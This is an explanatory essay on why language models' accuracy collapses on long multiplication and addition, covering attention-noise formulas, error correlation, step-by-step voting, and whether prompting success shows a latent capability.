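Raju and Netrapalli attribute the fall in accuracy to attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it writes a new one. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. An attention layer computes a "query" from the current token's vector and a "key" from each earlier one. Tokens whose keys match the query better receive a larger share of attention. The shares add up to 1, and the layer uses them as weights to average the tokens' vectors.

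To add one column of 128 + 367, a model needs one digit from each number and the carry. Ideally, these would receive all the attention and the rest of the text none. In practice, the queries and keys are slightly imprecise, so irrelevant tokens receive a little attention too. Each one has a tiny effect, but a longer context contains more of them, and together they shift the layer's output away from the correct value.

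The model ends each pass with a vector and, in Raju and Netrapalli's simplified picture, writes the token whose own vector is closest. A small error in the model's vector therefore doesn't change the output. If the correct digit is 7, a vector slightly off from 7's still produces a 7, and the next pass reads that 7 without the error. The model writes the wrong digit only when the error is large enough to bring its vector closer to another digit's.

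Errors build up within each pass rather than carrying over from one digit to the next. This happens because the model has to pick out a few tokens from an ever longer text. Every pass uses the same flawed queries and keys, so Raju and Netrapalli expect the errors in one answer to be correlated.

### From attention errors to a formula

Their formula gives the accuracy *a* for a problem of size *c*. In principle, *c* is the smallest number of tokens that a perfect model would have to process. They assume that this grows in proportion to the number of digits, so for multiplication *c* can simply be the length of the number that varies. The derivation has five steps:

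1. Take the largest error vector that occurs while the model writes an answer. The whole answer is correct if the squared length of this vector is below a threshold, τ².
2. The error can push the output towards several wrong tokens. Let *q* be the number of directions in which this can plausibly happen, and assume that the error in each direction follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *v*.
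3. If the stray contributions from *c* tokens all push the same way, their sum grows in proportion to *c*, and its square in proportion to *c*². So *v* = σ²*c*², where σ² is a constant that measures the noise.
4. The squared length of the error, divided by *v*, is the sum of *q* squared standard normal variables. Statisticians call its distribution chi-squared, and the probability that it stays below τ²/*v* is γ(*q*/2, τ²/(2*v*)) / Γ(*q*/2).
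5. Define *r* = *q*σ²/τ². This combines the noise and the threshold into one number, and τ²/(2*v*) becomes *q*/(2*rc*²).

The result is

*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here γ(*x*, *y*) is the integral of *t*^(*x* − 1) *e*^(−*t*) from 0 to *y*, and Γ(*x*) is the same integral taken to infinity, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. The quantity *rc*² is the average squared error as a fraction of the squared threshold.

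For example, when *q* is 2, the formula reduces to *a* = 1 − *e*^(−1/(*rc*²)). With *r* = 0.01, accuracy is 98% at five digits, 63% at ten, 22% at twenty and 6% at forty. Accuracy barely falls at first, then drops steeply, then declines slowly toward zero.

When *c* is large, accuracy falls in proportion to *c*^(−*q*). With *q* = 2, doubling the length divides accuracy by about four, and in the example accuracy falls by nearly that factor between twenty and forty digits. This exponent follows from the derivation in the paper's appendix, but the main text gives one twice as large, apparently by mistake.

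### What the fits give for multiplication

Raju and Netrapalli fitted *r* and *q* to their results for multiplying 7869 by numbers of varying length. The accuracies below, in per cent, are fitted values rather than measurements, calculated by putting their published values into the formula.

| Model and prompt | *r* | *q* | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, partial products | 0.0220 | 2.5 | 85 | 32 | 7 |
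| DeepSeek R1, partial products | 0.0168 | 5.5 | 97 | 28 | 1 |
| Pro, partial products | 0.0079 | 4.8 | over 99 | 72 | 10 |
| Flash, polynomials | 0.00382 | 4.6 | over 99 | 97 | 35 |

With one number fixed at four digits, the number of digit products grows in proportion to the other number's length, so accuracy would decline gently if errors were independent. If Flash with the polynomial prompt is right 97% of the time at ten digits, doubling the work at twenty digits should lower that to about 95%, but the fitted value is 35%.

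When *c* reaches 1/√*r*, the average squared error equals the squared threshold, and accuracy is around 60% for the values of *q* in the table. This point comes at about 7 digits for Flash with partial products, 11 for Pro, and 16 for Flash with polynomials. The polynomial prompt let Flash handle numbers about 2.4 times as long before accuracy fell to this level, but accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

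Accuracy falls faster with length when *q* is larger. This is why R1 does better than Flash at five digits but worse at twenty, and why no single length gives a fair ranking of the models.

With the polynomial prompt, *r* fell to about a sixth of its earlier value, as expected if the prompt's labels helped Flash attend to the right digits. But *q* nearly doubled, and the fit can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the new method.

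### When the model chooses its own method

The formula applies only if a model uses the same method at every length, because a different method would have a different *r* and *q*. When simply asked for a sum, Flash and R1 followed the curve, but no values of *r* and *q* fit Pro's erratic results. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was switching methods between lengths. When their seven-step addition prompt made Pro use a single method, its accuracy followed the curve too.

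Irregular accuracy can have other causes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each and reply with just the answer. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokens hold up to three digits, so numbers of other lengths end in a shorter token. This can't explain Pro's behaviour, because Gemini models appear to use one token per digit, and Bie and colleagues found no three-digit pattern in Gemini's errors.

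A change of method is therefore the more likely explanation for Pro, although Raju and Netrapalli inferred it from the shape of the curves and didn't identify the methods. If they are right, imposing a method makes it easier to predict a model's accuracy, and so how long a number it can handle.

However, Pro's fit with the imposed method gives a *q* of 0.56. The formula can still describe the curve, but *q* can't be the count of plausible wrong tokens here, because that count must be a whole number.

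### How much the good fits prove

Raju and Netrapalli tested eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and the formula fitted almost everywhere. This is impressive for two parameters, but smooth falling curves are easy to fit. Hou and colleagues tried four other formulas that stay high and then drop, and all four described their data about equally well. Their own theory is that correct and incorrect positions influence one another like magnets in a disordered material, but they say their data establish only that accuracy falls faster than exponentially, not why.

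Another possibility is that the risk of error simply rises a little with each step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes an error rate of

ε(*d*) = ε₀ + γ*d*/*L*

at step *d*. In this formula, ε₀ is the initial error rate, γ (here just a number) is the rate at which attention decays, and *L* is the number of steps over which attention remains sharp, which the paper puts at around a hundred. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% and climbs evenly to 0.5% by step 300. The chance of completing all 300 steps is then about 41%, compared with 74% at a constant 0.1%. The paper estimated the rates from the accuracy of whole solutions, without checking individual steps, and its tests went no further than 60 steps, where the extra fall is modest.

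Even if Raju and Netrapalli's theory is right, their fits don't show whether the errors are correlated. If stray contributions to the error were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the variance *v* would grow with *c* instead of *c*². The formula fits about equally well either way, because a larger *q* can make up for slower growth in the noise. The average misfit across all tasks is the same to two decimal places, and the best-fitting exponent lies between 1 and 2. Raju and Netrapalli chose *c*² because it gives smaller values of *q*, which are easier to interpret.

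Bie and colleagues found errors that look independent. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were "close carries", in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 128 + 367, the tens column adds up to 9, including the 1 carried from the ones column, so carrying by mistake would give 595 instead of 495.

The team selected sums with exactly 15 such borderline columns, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of these columns the model got right before its first close-carry error. If the model fails at each borderline column independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of getting exactly *i* right before failing is *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*. The counts often matched this formula closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models were less likely to fail at the last borderline column.

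This is evidence that errors within one answer are not strongly related. It doesn't show whether the risk of error grows with length, because every selected sum had the same number of borderline columns. The risk could be constant within each sum but higher in a 75-digit sum than in a 20-digit one.

Most of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were different. Their answers began as if one of the numbers had been shifted sideways, so that digits from different columns were added together. This looks much more like the model attending to the wrong one of many similar digits. The two explanations may therefore each account for different mistakes.

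### A direct look at attention

Raju and Netrapalli inferred faulty attention from accuracy alone. Liu (2026) measured attention in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, but in five small models and on a simpler task. Each model had to find one statement in a long text, such as one giving the secret code of the river, and repeat the four-digit code.

Length alone barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B still got at least 96% of the codes right with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, such as random words or numbers. When Liu filled the same space with statements in the same format, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% on texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same river. Statements in that format about other things made little difference.

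The measurements also show something like a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the selected attention heads gave the right statement more than half of their attention when there was no other text. The model's performance barely fell until that share dropped to about 35%, then worsened rapidly. Across the five models, attention on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the model lost on the correct code, while length explained at most 8%. Liu didn't alter the attention to see whether the answers changed, so these figures show that attention predicts failure but not that it causes it.

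If the same holds for arithmetic, a long multiplication is difficult because much of the text looks alike, rather than because it is long. The names in a prompt may then matter a great deal. The addition prompt for Codex reused the names FN and SN for a new, shorter list at every step, so by the end of a long sum the text contained many different values of FN, much like the river with many codes. In the polynomial prompt, each label, such as Q7, stands for only one digit. Nobody seems to have tested this difference on its own, and Codex needed only the most recent list, which may be easier to find.

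Length may matter more when a model has to reason. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, adding 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 36.0%. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) lists other results in which longer inputs hurt performance, including one with blank or hidden tokens.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) provides some evidence from inside a model doing arithmetic. It describes the carry as a continuous quantity that the model has to round to a whole number. Mistakes cluster where that quantity is close to a rounding boundary, which fits the close-carry errors. Noise in this quantity grows with the number of digits and with how many numbers the model adds at once. With enough noise, the model can get even totals far from a boundary wrong. This supports the idea of noise crossing a threshold, and it is a good reason to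 add partial products two at a time, as the 2022 prompt did.

### Short contexts and voting

If a model makes more errors per step as its context grows, splitting a long calculation into separate calls should make each step more reliable. Splitting should not help if errors are independent and occur at a fixed rate. At 0.1% per step, the chance of completing 1,200 steps without an error is 30%, even if each step runs in a fresh context.

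The Tower of Hanoi system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* splits the task as far as possible, into single moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini includes the general method, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns one move and the new position, which go into the next call. In trials on randomly chosen steps, the error rate per step stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, for several models. When models wrote all the moves in one long output, they failed on puzzles with far fewer moves.

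This is what one would expect if a growing context causes the errors, but the trials can't separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. Every step started from a correct position, so the calls were free of earlier mistakes as well as of earlier text, and Sinha and colleagues had found that past mistakes make new ones more likely. A better test would have one model do the same column steps in a single output and in separate calls, with correct earlier work in both cases and no voting.

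Splitting alone could not have completed the puzzle. At 99.9% reliability, a model has practically no chance of getting a million steps right in a row, however short each context is. The system therefore asked for each move several times and accepted one only when it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If *p* is the chance that a vote is right, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance of accepting the right move is

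1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion, so a run of a million moves would have no errors about 99.9% of the time. This is consistent with the team's error-free run, which also used *k* = 3.

Voting works whether or not long contexts cause errors, as long as different attempts don't repeat the same mistake, but sometimes they do. One move took 18 votes to settle, and in two wrong answers printed as examples, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2. The system also threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these more often contained mistakes that other attempts shared.

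The effect of majority voting also depends on whether the vote is taken after each step or only on the final total. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely increased the number of steps a model could do in one turn. Their test took votes only on the total after many steps, so a single slip anywhere in an attempt made its vote wrong. Voting after each step removes a slip before it carries into the next step.

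The million-step team also tried multiplication, with five- and six-digit numbers. GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly split each problem into two simpler ones, solved the pieces and combined the results, with votes at each stage. Accuracy rose with the number of votes required, reaching 100% on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit ones. The team kept the depth of splitting the same, so the improvement came from voting and gives little evidence about whether short contexts helped.

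Checking each result and retrying only the failures is an alternative to voting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, worked out when this is reliable. Suppose a procedure has *N* steps, a check rejects each attempt with probability at most ρ, and the model may try each step *R* times. If at most a share α of the accepted results are wrong, the chance of completing every step correctly is at least

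[(1 − ρ^*R*)(1 − α)]^*N*

Allowing more retries makes the model less likely to run out of attempts, but it doesn't prevent wrong results from passing the check. For a 95% chance of completing 1,200 steps without an error, fewer than about one in 23,000 accepted results can be wrong. A procedure for long multiplication would therefore need a very reliable check on every carry and copied digit.

Less context may not always be better. In experiments by the same team, four DeepSeek models had to solve the second of two unrelated mathematics problems. They succeeded 36.2% of the time when the prompt contained nothing from the first problem, 57.2% when it contained the first answer, and 58.3% when it also contained the reasoning. The prompts' instructions also differed, so the extra text may not have caused the improvement.

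## What success without training says about latent capability

When Codex multiplied correctly with the algorithmic prompt, it had the same weights as when it got such products wrong. It is tempting to conclude that Codex could multiply all along. The argument has four steps:

1. A model gets most long products wrong when asked directly and most of them right with an algorithmic prompt.
2. Its weights are the same in both cases.
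3. Apart from chance in picking tokens, a model's output depends only on its weights and the text it receives.
4. So the weights already supported correct multiplication, and the model had a latent capability to multiply.

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth drops a condition. The weights supported correct multiplication when the numbers came with this particular prompt. Installing tax software doesn't change a laptop's circuits either, but few people would say the laptop could already do taxes before the software was installed. The laptop could run programs, and the software supplied the rest. Similarly, how much a success shows about the weights depends on how much the prompt supplied.

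Some definitions of "latent" settle this question in advance. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. The fourth step is then true by definition, even when the prompt contains the entire method.

### Three explanations for a correct product

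One explanation is elicitation, meaning the model already had the ability to multiply and the prompt got it to use that ability. Another is instruction following, meaning the model could carry out written steps and the prompt supplied the method. Or the model may have learned from the prompt by inferring a general rule that it could apply to cases the examples don't cover. It would lose that rule once the prompt was removed.

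The explanations predict different results when the prompt or the problem changes:

| Test | Elicitation | Instruction following | Learning from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in every worked step | Little harm, because the examples are only a cue | The output repeats the errors | The model adopts the errors as a rule |
| Unfamiliar rules | The model falls back on ordinary arithmetic | It succeeds if the prompt states every step | It can succeed from examples alone, and more examples help |
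| Longer numbers | Accuracy depends on the model's own skill, whatever the length of the examples | It succeeds, apart from slips, while the prompt covers every kind of step | It succeeds if it found the general rule and fails on new cases if it found a narrower one |
| A very short prompt | A reminder to show the working is enough | It fails, because steps are missing | It fails, because there is too little to learn from |

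Codex's accuracy on addition fell to nearly zero when every step in the prompt contained errors. This fits poorly with the idea that the prompt only elicited an ability Codex already had. Zhou and colleagues described their method as teaching, but this result can't show whether Codex was learning from the prompt or just following it as instructions, because errors in the prompt would make it fail either way.

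Unfamiliar rules are a better test, and the answer seems to vary by model. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests of altered arithmetic, GPT-5 worked out most of the rules from examples alone, while GPT-4o-mini was better at following a stated rule than at finding one.

A single multiplication can also involve more than one of the three. With the 2022 prompt, Codex computed the direct products from what it had already learned, so that part was elicitation. It did the column additions by following written steps. When it split numbers into more groups than its examples did, it had either inferred the general rule or learned it already.

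For newer models, success with short prompts suggests that prompting draws out an ability the model already has. Raju and Netrapalli's two-step outline of long multiplication was enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro to multiply fairly long numbers. The much smaller Qwen-2.5 3B wrote out correct partial products when told only to calculate.

### Prompts that can make one model compute anything

Theoretical work on prompting gives a stronger reason to doubt the fourth step. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute any function that a Turing machine can, if it gets the right prompt. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that, given enough time, can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. For each of these functions, there is one finite prompt that makes the transformer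 give the correct answer for every input, however long.

The proof treats the prompt as a program, written in a small language designed to work on two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the digit at the current position, or halt. The transformer carries out one instruction at a time. As it goes, it writes a record from which it can reconstruct the state of the tapes.

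This transformer writes on the order of *t* log *t* tokens to do a task that takes a Turing machine *t* steps. The school method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes on the order of *n*² steps, so the transformer would need to write on the order of *n*² log *n* tokens.

The theorem concerns a transformer the team built for the purpose, and it assumes exact arithmetic. Trained models round their calculations and make mistakes. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) came closer to practice in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* by using Gemini 1.5 Pro, an existing Google model, with its weights unchanged.

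The language model ran a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that works on a row of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the result to the end of the row and deletes the first symbol. A Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules can imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

Each call to Gemini contained the full list of rules and one pair of symbols. Gemini had to reply with the one or two symbols that the matching rule gives, and software then updated the row. In a test of all 2,027 rules, Gemini always picked the most probable token and got every rule right. So Gemini and this software could in principle multiply numbers of any length.

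This would be impractical because it requires so many calls to the model. Moving the imitated machine one place to the right along its tape takes 980,400 calls if the row has 100 symbols, according to the paper's formula.

Success under some prompt is weak evidence of a latent capability unless we can limit how much the prompt contributed. Gemini 1.5 Pro only found a pair of symbols in a list and copied out the entry. If success with unchanged weights were enough to show a latent capability, the model would have one for every computable task, from long multiplication to perfect chess.

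The experiment is much better evidence of instruction following. Gemini applied each rule correctly even though the rules have no familiar arithmetic meaning it could rely on. This is consistent with the poor results Yan and colleagues got when they replaced digits with arbitrary symbols, because their models had to calculate with the symbols, while Gemini only had to look up one rule per call.

### What the prompt leaves to the model

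One reply to this objection is that a short prompt can't contain the answers. Qiu and colleagues make this point about their own theorem, since a finite prompt can't list the answers to infinitely many questions. The point also applies to ordinary tests on numbers of limited length. There are 8.1 million ways to multiply a four-digit number by a three-digit one, and Codex's window held 8,000 tokens. Codex must have calculated its correct answers to new problems, whether in its written steps or in its layers.

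The reply rules out a prompt that supplies the answers, but a prompt could still supply the method. A complete method for multiplication works for all 8.1 million products and is short enough to fit easily into a prompt.

A better measure of a prompt's contribution is how much work it leaves to the model. With the Lag system's prompt, the model only has to find and copy an entry. The detailed prompt for Qwen-2.5 3B includes the whole single-digit multiplication table, so the model does little more than look up products and add mostly round numbers. The algorithmic prompt for Codex spells out how to shift and add but leaves the model to produce 8 + 7 = 15 and 8 × 367 = 2936. Raju and Netrapalli's outline leaves the model to do almost everything.

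A correct product is good evidence that the model could already do whatever the prompt left out. The prompt left out small sums and short products for Codex, and nearly all of long multiplication for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A simple experiment is to shorten a working prompt one part at a time until the model fails. Zhou and colleagues did something similar with addition by removing the carry equation. Accuracy fell significantly, so Codex did not reliably supply the carry rule itself, even though it had surely seen the rule many times in training.

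### What counts as having a capability

Whether the model "already could" multiply also depends on what a capability is. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two options. One is to say that a model *f* has capability *g* over a set of inputs *A*:

*f*|ₐ ≈ *g*

A model has a capability in this sense if its answers match those of a function *g*, here multiplication, for inputs in a set *A*. Codex lacked the capability for long numbers if *A* contains bare questions, but largely had it if *A* contains the same questions preceded by the algorithmic prompt. These statements are consistent, and the argument from unchanged weights fails because it switches from one set to the other.

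The other option is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out the calculation. On this view, a model can add if it contains an addition circuit, whether or not that circuit is active. Gemma 2 9B, for example, still had its ordinary addition when prompts from Ye and colleagues made its answers one too high.

Long multiplication is harder to classify as a latent capability, because a model that writes out its steps may contain no circuit for the whole calculation. It needs circuits for the separate steps, and the text stores the intermediate results. A search for a multiplication circuit could therefore find nothing, even in a model that multiplies well step by step.

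### What "trying" could mean for a model

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define a capability by what a model does when it tries. They identify the model with its weights and architecture, and count the prompt among the background conditions. They compare the model to a person who can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. Poor lighting can make that person fail, but doesn't remove the ability.

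Harding and Sharadin reject the simple definition that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some conditions, because a model can succeed by accident or by doing something else. For example, a prompt might contain an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, followed by the question 23 + 34, and the model would give the right answer without doing any addition.

They therefore add the condition that the model is "trying" to do the task, meaning that its output is best explained as being directed at that task. A model can do a task if there are circumstances in which it reliably succeeds whenever it is trying. The term doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

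They test whether a model is trying to do a task by checking that its output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same otherwise. If a model is trying to multiply 128 by 367, replacing 367 with 368 should change its answer from 46976 to 47104. Asking for "the product of" the numbers instead of telling the model to multiply them should make no difference. The model that always outputs 57 fails because its answer stays the same when the numbers change.

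A model given an algorithmic prompt might be working toward the correct product or following the written steps. Both normally give the same answer, but errors in the prompt can distinguish them. A model working toward the correct result should ignore a faulty step, while one following the prompt should reproduce it. Consistent errors ruined Codex's additions, so it seems to have been following the steps.

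Codex may still have been adding. Harding and Sharadin accept that someone who uses a rule of thumb can have the ability, as long as the rule always gives the right answer. The column method does, so on their account a model can add or multiply if it reliably follows the method.

This makes their definition broader than it looks. It allows a prompt that supplies the method, though not one from which the model merely repeats the answer. To find out what the model contributed, we still have to check what the prompt left out.

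The account works better for the Lag system. Gemini's output in any one call is best explained as the result of looking up a rule, and only the long series of calls amounts to multiplication. Harding and Sharadin also suggest that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, the combination should count as a new model. The ability to multiply would then belong to Gemini and the software together. The same goes for systems that split a multiplication into separate calls and vote on the results.

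### When a model answers at once

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it is unlikely to produce the kind of text that would use that ability.

When a model answers a long multiplication immediately and gets it wrong, the answer usually does seem to be an attempt at the product. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were close to the true products, so they clearly depended on the numbers in the question. The model could not find the exact product without writing out the steps, but it may have been able to write them out and tended not to.

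Qwen3.5-397B is the clearest case of missing inclination. It started getting four-digit products right after being shown only a few solved examples, with no method. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples work partly by getting a model to try the right task, while chain of thought raises its chance of success once it is trying. Codex, by contrast, wrote out its working when given a chain-of-thought prompt, but that wasn't enough without a reliable way to add.

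Definitions of capability based on trying have a problem when a model would succeed if it wrote out the steps but never does. Harding and Sharadin discuss a possible fix, requiring that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, this means a reasonable probability of writing the necessary text.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, develop a similar idea for models that receive further training. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so the mere possibility of a correct answer isn't evidence of capability. They focus on what a model can produce within a realistic budget of attempts and computing, which they call its accessible support. Some outputs are common, some are rare but appear with enough attempts, and some require a series of unlikely steps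 that ordinary sampling can't reliably complete. They call training elicitation if it makes accessible outputs more common and creation if it brings new ones within reach.

Suppose a model writes out long multiplication in one of every 200 unprompted attempts, and gets the product right in 80% of those and none of the others. Its overall success rate is 0.4%, which would look like failure in a normal test, but 1,000 attempts would include about four correct answers with full working. A model that picked a seven-digit number at random would be right about once in nine million attempts. If a prompt made the first model write out the steps every time, its accuracy would rise to 80%, and the prompt would be eliciting an ability the model already had.

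*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities from absent ones in a similar way, by requiring a success rate far enough above zero to exclude lucky guesses. In both cases, the distinction depends on how many attempts we allow. This is reasonable for practical purposes, but it means that we can't tell from a single test whether a capability is there.

Some newer models show their working even when told not to. When such a model gets a product right with a detailed prompt, the prompt isn't the reason it showed its working.

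### When a model leaves the steps

The cause of failure is harder to identify when a model starts on the prescribed steps and then departs from them. If it miscopies a digit and carries on in the right format, it is still attempting the procedure, so the problem is ability. If it writes that the full working would be too long, a natural explanation is that it was not inclined to continue. But it might also have failed if it had continued, and its statement can't rule this out.

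When a model answers before finishing the multiplication procedure, a researcher could test whether it is able to finish by replacing the early answer with the next line of the procedure and letting the model continue. If it then finished correctly, it had the ability to complete the steps but was inclined to stop early. If it soon made mistakes, stopping early had hidden a lack of ability.

A model that can do each step of long multiplication may still fail to do them all in a row, so testing single steps isn't enough.

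Sun and colleagues give two explanations for models' failures on algorithm problems. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale solved 92% of the problems that needed only simple methods such as brute-force search, but 49% of those that needed dynamic programming or similar methods. The researchers argue that training on problems and solutions doesn't show a model why those methods work, which would mean the model lacks the ability. They also blame the habit of abandoning a correct plan partway, which looks more like a matter of inclination.

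A problem counted as solved if at least one of a set number of attempts was right. An occasional change of plan would therefore lower the score only slightly, since another attempt could succeed. A large gap would then mean that the model abandoned its plan almost every time or lacked the ability.

Harding and Sharadin propose to measure a model's ability by discarding outputs in which it wasn't trying. Suppose a model follows the steps in 60 of 100 multiplications and gets 57 of those right. Its overall accuracy is at least 57%, but its accuracy when it tries is 95%. The 95% figure is the better measure of ability only if the problems it tried and the ones it didn't are equally hard. If the model mostly stops following the steps when the numbers are long, 95% describes its ability on short ones. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

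### Comparison with fine-tuning

Researchers can train a model on the same steps instead of putting them in its prompt. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on four parts of multiplication: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, extracting a digit from a number and attaching a digit to the left of another number. They then trained it on complete written solutions. Their example, 5847 × 2 = 11694, closely resembles an algorithmic prompt. Its steps include multiplying 7 × 2 to get 14, adding the carry, comparing the total with 10, writing the 4 and carrying the 1.

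They report that this kind of training significantly improves a model's ability to carry out such procedures and to generalise. But a gain from fine-tuning is as ambiguous as a gain from prompting, because the training may have taught Llama the steps or made it more likely to write out steps it could already do.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that could help to tell these apart. A latent capability and an absent one can look identical before training, so they measure how much information the model has to absorb from the training examples. Their measure, excess description length, is

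EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example *i* just before it trains on that example, and *L* is the trained model's average loss on new examples. The loss is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. It is 10 bits if *p* is 1/1024 and 1 bit if *p* is 1/2.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and each model's loss falls from 10 bits to 1. If the first model's loss reaches 1 bit after a single example, its EDL is 9 bits. If the second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000, its EDL is about 4,500 bits. The two models could have matching accuracy both before and after training, but the first result looks like elicitation and the second like teaching. The measure can mislead, because a single example can also reveal a lot about an unknown rule, and a model may improve quickly at first just by learning the answer format.

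Experiments with very small fine-tunes suggest that elicitation can take very little training. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits of information in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance, and that teaching takes orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. It is hard to see how so few weights could hold a new skill, so in this respect a small fine-tune can be better evidence of a latent capability than a long prompt, which has room for a complete method. However, the fine-tune changes the weights and the prompt does not. The model also has to be capable enough to begin with. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation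 of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 samples of DeepSeek R1's reasoning were enough to bring out much of the reasoning performance of a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse.
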